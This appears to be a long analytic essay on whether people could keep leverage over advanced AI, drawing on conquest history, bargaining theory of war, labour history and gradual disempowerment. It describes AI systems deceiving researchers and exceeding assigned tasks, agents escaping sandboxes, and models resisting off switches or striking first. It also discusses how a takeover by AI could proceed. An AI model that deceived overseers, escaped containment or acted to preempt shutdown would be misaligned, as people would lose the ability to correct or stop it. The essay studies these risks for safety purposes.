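An AI system trying to take over would probably begin with far fewer resources than humanity as a whole. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that fairly modest advantages in technology and strategy allowed small groups of Europeans to take control of large regions. An AI system might likewise be able to take over without being vastly more capable than everyone else combined.

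Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 the Aztec Empire, home to several million people, had fallen. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. With a few thousand men at most, he gained control of much of the Indian Ocean's trade for Portugal, a country of little more than a million people.

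Disease greatly helped the Spanish conquests in the Americas. The people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove Cortés out in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed the new emperor and a large share of the population before Cortés returned. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, seems to have killed Atahualpa's father before Pizarro's campaign, and the war over the succession left the Inca Empire divided. But disease gave the Portuguese no comparable advantage in Asia, where people had long lived with smallpox. Their success there suggests that a small force can win without an epidemic.

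All three commanders needed local allies. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, alongside tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs, so it's misleading to say that 500 men conquered Mexico. The Cañari and other Andean peoples fought for the Spanish against the Incas. A local privateer called Timoji encouraged Albuquerque to attack Goa and helped him do it.

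Humanity is divided, so an AI system could gain allies as the Spanish did in Mexico, by offering one government or company help against its rivals. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone, and the Spanish crown rewarded them with privileges, but they lived under Spanish rule for the next three centuries. However, an AI system that needs human allies could fail if people refuse to help it.

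Also, Kokotajlo chose these cases because the small force won. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. The victories show that a small force can win, but we can't estimate from them how often it does.

The conquerors won because they had steel, horses, ocean-going ships and experience from earlier conquests, not because they were more intelligent. This fits Henrich's emphasis on accumulated culture. Divisions among the conquerors didn't save the Aztecs. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Narváez to arrest Cortés, but Cortés defeated him and recruited most of his soldiers. So even if AI agents don't act as a single group, conflicts among them won't necessarily protect anyone else.

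### What happened to large animals

The last premise is that the weaker group comes to depend on the newcomer's choices. People now protect gorillas, but many other large animals died out. Around 50,000 years ago, the continents had more than 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals weighing over 44 kilograms. At least 97 of those genera had disappeared by 10,000 years ago. Australia lost about 88% of its genera of large mammals, South America 83% and North America 72%, while Eurasia lost roughly a third and Africa roughly a fifth. African animals had evolved alongside humans, so they may have been better at avoiding them.

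Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to people. Many North American species died out as the last ice age ended, when temperatures and vegetation changed quickly. Fossil footprints suggest that people had reached the continent thousands of years earlier, and archaeologists have found convincing signs of hunting for only a few of the lost genera. Mammoths on St Paul Island, off Alaska, died out about 5,600 years ago, when no people lived there, probably because they ran short of fresh water.

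But large animals had survived the end of many earlier ice ages. Ground sloths also lasted about 5,000 years longer on Caribbean islands than on the American mainland, and disappeared only after people reached the islands. The clearest evidence comes from New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers arrived in the thirteenth century. All nine species of moa, which were large flightless birds, were gone within about two hundred years, with no great change in the climate. Climate probably contributed to many of the continental losses, but the island cases show that the arrival of people alone could be enough to cause extinctions.

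These extinctions also suggest that "choices" may be the wrong word, because people could have exterminated the moa without deciding to. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters who killed them slightly faster than they could reproduce might not have noticed the decline in their lifetimes.

Many species live alongside stronger ones. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves mostly ignore the young monkeys and hunt rodents, which seem easier to catch with the herd nearby. People usually swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to wipe them out, and hardly think about plankton. Greater capability might help coexistence, since it makes conflicts easier to avoid as well as easier to win. For example, AI systems might find it easier to build new power stations than to fight over existing ones.

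This is a good reason to doubt that being weaker automatically leads to extinction. But counting all the species that coexist overstates the chances of survival, because most pairs of species need very different things. Wild horses and cattle farmers both need grassland, and farmers have taken most of it. According to *The Selfish Machine*, people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total weight of all mammals. The comparison with plankton would be less apt the more AI systems competed with people for resources such as land and electricity.

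People also differ from plankton and moa in ways that could change the outcome. Moa couldn't organise a defence, threaten the settlers' crops or offer the settlers anything except meat and feathers. People can foresee a conflict with AI agents, and they could make it damaging for the agents.

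## Protection through the power to resist and retaliate

If people can inflict losses on AI agents in a conflict, the agents have a reason to avoid one. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument about people in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others. Hobbes thought that this ability by itself leaves everyone in constant fear. But it also gives even the strongest a reason to accept common rules, because no one is strong enough to do without them.

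In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a rational species without even this much power, living among people but too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought people would owe these creatures humane treatment but not justice. The creatures could have no property, because people could take anything from them at will. For Hume, rules of justice exist because they are useful to those who follow them, and people would gain nothing by following them with creatures that couldn't hurt anyone.

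Hume thought that people plainly stood in this position towards animals. He said Europeans had been tempted to imagine that they stood in the same position towards the peoples of the Americas, and had then thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". His example suggests that humane treatment may not last long once justice has gone. If AI agents became strong enough, people would be in the position of the weak creatures Hume described.

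### Why fighting is usually a bad bargain

Whether people would be that weak depends on how much harm they could still do, and the theory of war offers a way to quantify this. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight, given that war destroys things the two sides could have shared.

Suppose two sides dispute a stake worth 100. If they fight, the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning it all and the weaker side has a 30% chance. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, fighting leaves the stronger side with 70 − 10 = 60 and the weaker side with 30 − 10 = 20. These two figures are the disagreement point, meaning what each side ends up with if bargaining fails. They add up to 80 because fighting uses up 20 of the original 100. Any split of the 100 that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 is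 therefore better for both sides than fighting.

If the whole stake counts as 1, the general rule is

p − c₁ < stronger side's share < p + c₂

Here p is the stronger side's chance of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are the stronger and weaker sides' losses from fighting. The rule assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide the stake. Fearon argues that governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues until a compromise exists, even when the stake itself seems impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which two princes can't both occupy.

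In the example, the weaker side can get at most 40, which is 30 for its 30% chance of winning plus the 10 its opponent would lose by fighting. It can therefore gain leverage by becoming more likely to win or by increasing its opponent's losses from a war. A side with no chance of winning can still have the second kind of leverage, as wasps do with a gardener. If people were certain to lose to AI agents but could still inflict losses of 10, they could hold out for a share of up to 10. Hume's creatures have neither kind of leverage, so they would get nothing under the rule. Mohseni's model of humans and AI includes a similar cost-of-conflict term.

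A deal can be better than war and still be very bad for one side. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of research on the subject, gives the example of Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents of silver. Rome destroyed Carthage less than a century later. People who could still hurt AI agents might likewise avoid a war but end up far worse off than they were before advanced AI existed.

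Some deal is nearly always better than war, so Fearon has to explain why wars happen. One of his explanations is that the sides may disagree about who would win. In the example, suppose the weaker side wrongly thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. It will then refuse anything below 50, while the stronger side still refuses anything below 60, and together those demands exceed the 100 available. The sides could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but a side that admits to weakness gets a worse deal. Each therefore has a reason to bluff and to distrust what the other says about its strength.

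### Bargaining with a side that is growing stronger

War can also break out when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose that both expect the stronger side's chance of winning to rise from 70% to 95%. After that, the stronger side can get 95 − 10 = 85 by fighting, so it won't settle for less, and the weaker side can expect at most 15. But the weaker side can get 30 − 10 = 20 on average by fighting now, so it does better to fight, even though both sides would prefer a peaceful split.

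This is a commitment problem, meaning that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Both sides would do better than war if the stronger side could permanently hand over 30 today and keep 70. But nothing stops the stronger side from taking the 30 back once it is strong enough. The weaker side will prefer to fight whenever the shift in the odds is greater than the combined cost of war, as in the example, where the shift is 25 percentage points and the cost is 20.

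Smaller shifts can also lead to war, because 15 is the best that the weaker side could hope for later. Fearon's own model is less generous. The rising side makes the demands in each period and leaves its opponent just enough to prevent a war. It can sweeten the deal by giving up the whole stake in the first period, but war is still rational for the declining side when

δp₂ − p₁ > c₂(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c₂ is the declining side's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much both sides care about the next period compared with this one. If they care more about the future, a smaller shift in power is enough to cause a war.

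The declining side in this model fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even if it doesn't fear a future attack, and even though neither side has misunderstood the other or wants conquest for its own sake. Fearon applies this to 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military strength. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but no one could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. He doubts that this problem alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

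Powell (2006) points out that the same problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Paying off a rival can make it a bigger threat, a problem Baliga and Sjöström call Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him in peace.

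Whether a shift in power leads to war depends largely on whether it is gradual or sudden. Baliga and Sjöström show that a series of small deals can prevent war if a rival's strength grows smoothly with its wealth and both sides can at least keep short-term promises. But if one more concession would make the rival's strength jump, the other side may prefer to fight.

Keeping the peace through small concessions is not necessarily good for the side that makes them. In some versions of the gradual model, one side gives up a little of its share in every period because each loss is too small to be worth a war. People who handed over control to AI agents in this way might end up disempowered without ever having a reason to fight.

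### Would AI agents and people go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as humanity. He counts any large, sustained and violent conflict with them as a war, so the AI side could be one system, a swarm of identical agents or a group of AI corporations, and wouldn't need a government of its own. He concludes that three causes of war would be unusually strong in such a conflict.

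People can disagree about who would win a war between humans and AI systems because no such war has ever been fought. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and biological weapons that would kill people might do nothing to a computer. AI systems may also behave differently in a war than in tests. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested.

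Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, because two sides that are equally unsure might still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore gives reasons why their estimates would differ. AI systems may reason from evidence in unfamiliar ways, and both sides may bluff. People may also be so used to thinking of AI as an obedient tool that they never consider bargaining with it. A government that is certain of victory will see no reason to offer AI systems anything.

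A large or fast shift in power toward AI systems would make a lasting bargain harder. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and they may also speed up their own development, as METR's November findings suggest they have begun to do at Anthropic. They sometimes seem to gain abilities suddenly, but some of these apparent jumps may come from tests that give no credit for partly correct answers, so the evidence for sudden shifts is weaker than the evidence for fast ones.

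People would be the declining side in this conflict. By the logic of the 95% example, they would have a reason to attack AI systems while they still could, and AI systems that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. People's power to stop AI therefore protects them now, but it could also give a misaligned system a reason to act early.

However, while Germany in 1914 couldn't decide how fast Russia built railways, people can decide how fast to build AI. They could avoid the problem by not making AI agents stronger, provided that all the developers cooperated.

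**Few natural limits on fighting.** Once a war has started, both sides may prefer to keep it limited, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a total war while its opponent holds back gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

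The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies hold back by relying on focal points. These are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a river, a coastline, or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many of them work because both sides have something similar to lose. For example, each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. But AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing other people.

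The argument about focal points is the weakest of the three. It mainly explains why a war might escalate, and it assumes that the two sides have little in common. Developers train today's AI systems on human writing, which often describes limits such as rivers, coastlines and the laws of war, so the systems might recognise the same limits as people. Fearon also thinks that two sides that both want to hold back could usually agree on limits by talking. But neither point would solve the basic problem that people might have no equivalent of a city to threaten in return.

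### Goldstein's remedies and their limits

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. To limit power shifts, he suggests slowing the growth of capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. He would create new focal points by separating civilian AI systems from military ones, or by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a cluster of computers that people would destroy in retaliation. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

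He also proposes making peace more valuable. Trade would give both sides more to lose from a war, which is partly why he and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed property and contract rights for AI systems. Including AI systems in democratic politics might also help prevent war, since democracies rarely fight one another.

Some of these remedies work against others. If AI systems were more like people, they might find it easier to agree on limits with people, but also to cooperate with one another. Goldstein elsewhere suggests making AI systems very different from one another so that they would struggle to act together. An Antarctic state would create a clear border, but it would also give AI systems somewhere to build factories and data centres out of human reach, which would be a concession like Ethelred's. Better tests and slower growth don't have these drawbacks, and they would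 help even if people could never bargain with AI systems.

The analysis applies only to AI of roughly human power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have almost no reason to bargain with people, because they could fight at very little risk to themselves. Goldstein thinks the range between these extremes is wide, but AI systems might not stay in it for long if they keep improving quickly. Some systems might also be far better than people at hacking but still unable to repair a cooling pump. A strategy based on retaliation has to work while AI is in this range, and then either keep it there or give way to something else.

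### Stopping AI systems as leverage

People's clearest leverage over AI agents today is the ability to stop them. A company can end a training run, hold back a model or cut the power to a data centre without the agents' consent.

It would be harder for people to keep the ability to switch AI systems off if those systems could contest it. Like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, they might have a reason to resist an off switch. Goldstein points out that an agreement to keep the switch would also be an agreement about who holds power, as with the Finnish islands. Accepting the switch would weaken the AI systems, and giving it up would weaken people. A compromise on letting AI systems improve themselves would be difficult for the same reason, because allowing a little self-improvement would also shift a little power to them.

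An off switch may also reward whoever acts first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If the stronger side in the earlier example has an 85% chance of winning when it strikes first and only a 55% chance when the weaker side does, it will attack unless it gets at least 75. The weaker side will attack unless it gets at least 35. Together they require 110, so no split of 100 satisfies both.

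People and AI systems could face a similar situation. People might easily stop a system that runs only in one company's data centre, but struggle to stop it once it has copied itself onto computers around the world. So both sides would have a reason to hurry, and people might have to decide based on weak evidence.

A threat to switch off AI also has to be believable. If switching off a system would close hospitals, an AI agent might reasonably doubt that anyone would do it. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which a threat becomes believable because only a very aggressive opponent would ignore it. Ignoring the threat is then a sign that the opponent will do worse later, so it makes sense to fight at once. A rule that people will shut down any AI system that disables its own monitoring might work in this way. But the threat would be much less believable if ordinary faults often disabled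 monitoring too, because people could then infer little about the system's goals from a breach.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has stopped some of its work several times since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Immediately afterward, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for certain runs, including runs in which they could execute code. It then stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

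The pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training runs of this kind were still on hold, but smaller runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI had a reason for caution besides the break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety policy.

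In a second pause, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then restricted internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October.

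OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model tried to deceive researchers and exceeded its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

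Anthropic announced on 30 November that it, too, would postpone training. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that Anthropic had delayed the full internal use of one advanced model and suspended public releases of new ones. Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

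These decisions show that companies can still stop, even when it is expensive. OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when shareholders had an interest in faster releases.

But the pauses lasted weeks, and competition makes longer ones harder. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks that stopping AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

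Anthropic's new waiting period shows the same pressure. The company will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, a small version of Goldstein's proposal to restrict AI's role in improving AI. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to the fear of falling behind and investors' demands for fast releases.

The pauses also applied to training, internal use and models that weren't yet on sale, so they are little guide to how disruptive it would be to withdraw a model that banks and hospitals already rely on. OpenAI's researchers considered losing their coding agents for only three months a major loss, and such losses are likely to grow as more organisations reorganise their work around agents. People could then lose this leverage even if no AI system resisted them.

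It's also uncertain whether stopping would work against systems that resisted. The models in the paused training runs aren't known to have done anything to keep the runs going. But before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted research environments. According to ANI, the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them.

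OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, and said that no route to the internet was both trivially easy to exploit and hidden from its monitors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. The agents in OpenAI's exercise tried to escape because the company told them to, so their success is evidence of their abilities, not their goals. But shutdown and monitoring systems also run on software, and they give people leverage only as long as people can find the flaws before a hostile agent does.

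## Protection through being needed: the historical and economic record

People can have leverage without being able to hurt anyone, because they can refuse to cooperate. Governments need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and obey most laws without a police officer watching. Companies need staff and customers. Many writers on AI think this dependence is a large part of why governments and companies treat people tolerably well, and they worry that capable AI agents will end it.

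Being needed protects the weaker party only if the stronger party loses something when cooperation stops and the weaker party is free to stop. Both conditions hold for the bad-tempered cook, but only the first holds for a slave, who is not free to stop. Debates about AI and jobs also tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether people will have work, whether it will pay enough to live on, and whether it will give them any leverage.

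### Horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would reduce the role of human workers just as tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming. But new technology at first increased the demand for horses in America. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to over 21 million, as railways spread across the country. Trains took over the long journeys, but horses were still needed to haul goods to and from the station.

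The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at around 26 million in the late 1910s. American farms had about a thousand tractors in 1910, a quarter of a million in 1920 and over four million in 1960, while cars and lorries replaced horses on the roads. By 1960 only about three million of the animals were left, because owners had bred fewer foals and sent many unwanted animals to slaughter. Britain's horse population also fell, and the economic historian Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it would not have paid for their feed.

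Being needed seems to have protected the number of horses more than their welfare. The horses that pulled city streetcars often wore out within about five years. The United States now has six or seven million horses, mostly for riding, racing and company, and they probably live better than the streetcar horses did. Horses never had bargaining power, since they couldn't strike, vote or own land. Their history bears on whether people will have work that pays enough to live on, but it isn't evidence about what happens to workers who can bargain.

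### Soldiers, rioters and voters

The history of the vote is a better test of bargaining. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. An elite could hand out money instead, but poorer people know that the payments may stop once the threat of revolution has passed. This is a commitment problem like Fearon's, and the vote helps to solve it because it is harder to take back.

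Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this account. It followed riots, including one in which a crowd burned much of central Bristol. The act raised the number of voters from roughly 500,000 to 800,000. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to outbreaks of rural rioting were more likely to elect reformers. But threats can fail. In 1848 the Chartists, a working-class movement, petitioned Parliament for the vote with nearly two million genuine signatures. The government filled London with soldiers and volunteer constables, and Parliament didn't extend the vote again until 1867.

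Mass warfare gave people another kind of leverage. About four in ten British men couldn't vote before the First World War. In 1918 Parliament enfranchised nearly all men and most women over 30, and the electorate grew from under 8 million to over 21 million. Canada had linked the vote to the war more explicitly in 1917, when it enfranchised soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters but not most other women.

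In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage find a similar pattern in taxation. Countries that raised mass armies for the world wars increased taxes on the rich far more than countries that didn't. The top American income tax rate, for example, rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Extending the vote had much less effect by itself. Scheve and Stasavage think arguments about fairness explain much of the increase, because a government that drafted poor men to fight found it hard to refuse to tax the rich more heavily. They doubt this will happen again, since modern armies need fewer soldiers.

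Weapons may have shifted power in this way for thousands of years. One example is the change from bronze to iron, cited in Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025). Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm armies of foot soldiers, and after they adopted it, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

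The link between being needed and gaining rights has plenty of counterexamples. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war or the threat of a revolution. About 380,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, but most Black people in the South couldn't vote until 1965. French women made shells for the same war, but the French Senate refused them the vote in 1922. The Soviet Union put over 30 million people into uniform in the Second World War and never offered them a free election. So a government's need for soldiers and workers seems to make concessions more likely, mainly where people can already organise and refuse.

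### When need led to force

Rulers who need people's work sometimes take away their freedom to refuse it. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that this is most tempting where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. Free workers there could leave and farm for themselves, so a landlord would have to pay them almost everything they produced. A landlord with the government's backing would rather stop them from leaving. Russia's law code of 1649 permanently bound peasants to their lords' estates.

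The Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, made every surviving worker more valuable. English lords tried to hold wages down by law but largely failed, and serfdom in England slowly died out. But in much of eastern Europe, lords tightened serfdom over the following centuries. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, 2011) helps explain the difference. Labor scarcity makes a worker's output more valuable, which encourages coercion, but it can also raise what the worker could earn after running away, which discourages coercion.

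Planters in the American South needed the nearly four million people they held in slavery in 1860, and went to war to keep them. On many Caribbean sugar islands, being needed didn't even protect enslaved people's lives, because planters worked them to death and bought replacements. If AI agents or their owners still depended on human labour, they might also find it cheaper to compel people than to pay them, especially if constant surveillance made it hard to escape or organise.

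### Oil states

Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people less. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing what its people earn. The "resource curse" is the theory that such countries end up poorer and less free than they would have been without the resource.

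Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

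Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so something else must explain the gap. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt, and Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a long rebellion in Dhofar province. Norway avoided the curse because it already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen.

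Researchers also dispute how strong the resource curse is. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported in 1995 that economies dependent on resource exports grew more slowly. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte replied in 2008 that this may reverse cause and effect, because a badly governed country struggles to build other industries and so depends on its mines. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) found such a tendency, but only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies.

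The record therefore suggests that income that doesn't depend on ordinary people removes one reason to treat them well, and that this does the most damage where they already had little political power. But even oil states need human soldiers, officials and police.

### Two arguments about losing all of this at once

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could make people unnecessary to the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They think all three serve people partly because of deliberate choices such as voting, and partly because they have always needed human work and thought. The protection this need provides is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

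**The economy.** Wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by producing things and spend it on things they want, so companies make what people want. If AI replaces human labour, workers no longer get that money. Companies that keep people making the decisions may lose to those that don't, and workers have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably lose ground first to teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from those values before AI agents work alone.

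Culture has always depended on people to carry and repeat ideas. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems could keep such a belief going without human believers. A small and harmless precedent is "Sydney", a moody persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring it out in other companies' systems.

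Finally, the state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments know that police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and relied on AI for surveillance and force would have much less to fear from its citizens. Elections could continue, but politicians might base most of their decisions on AI advice that nobody could properly check.

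Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another would only move the burden. If wages collapsed, for example, voters could make the government share out the profits of AI. But people who once supported the government with their taxes would then depend on it for their income, just as it was losing its other reasons to listen to them. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

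People could grow richer but control a shrinking part of what happens. In a more severe outcome, AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford food.

Drago and Laine reach similar conclusions by asking what powerful people would want. They compare AI to oil and call the resulting problem the intelligence curse. A government pays for schools partly because educated people later pay more tax, and a company offers generous parental leave partly because good staff could go elsewhere. Once AI does the work, neither investment brings a return. The curse could be worse than oil's because AI won't run out and could also replace soldiers and officials. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

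Oil states have turned out so differently that the analogy works better as a warning than as a forecast. It suggests that the order of events matters, since Norway built its institutions before it found oil. *Position* (2026) draws this conclusion. It proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process and argues that governments should pass it while they still have a reason to care about their citizens' incomes.

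### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. He argues that some people will still own the companies and data centres and run the governments. If their AI systems are honest and do as they ask, these people will foresee their own loss of influence and have strong reason to prevent it. Davidson thinks the likely result is extreme power for a few, unless the AI systems are misaligned, in which case he sees misalignment as the real problem. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is competent and on their side.

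Jan Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that the people nominally in charge of large institutions often serve them more than they control them. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. An AI system aligned with a ministry might likewise serve the ministry rather than the minister. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose their power gradually or without noticing. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later kings gave way because they knew this had happened. That looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender than a gradual loss of power.

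One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests a less violent route. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI does as it likes. Rivals would have to make similar bargains to keep up. This is possible, but it requires leaders who care little about what happens after them. The dispute is secondary for most people, because they lose their leverage under both Davidson's account and Kulveit's.

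Another criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding into catastrophe almost unopposed. People organise, strike and vote based on what they believe about new technology. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause an upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. The idea of gradual disempowerment is no longer obscure, since CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) presented it to a general audience in October.

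Jedlička is right that history offers few examples of whole populations giving up power quietly. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect economic pressure and AI surveillance to weaken it. Strikes and protests work because governments and companies need people. Resistance therefore has the best chance of succeeding before AI has replaced many people, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

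### Comparative advantage

These arguments assume that AI could leave people with little useful work. Many economists doubt this because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from dividing up work even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose an AI agent can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 letters in an hour, while a clerk can draft 1 contract or answer 10 letters. Answering 10 letters takes the agent time in which it could have drafted 5 contracts, but takes the clerk time in which she could have drafted only 1. If there aren't enough agents to do everything, a firm gains by leaving letters to the clerk, and it could pay her up to the value of 5 contracts an hour, which is more than she could ever earn by drafting contracts herself.

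In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith uses this principle to argue that people might keep well-paid work however capable AI becomes. His argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as computing power, since computing power being used to answer letters can't also be used to design drugs.

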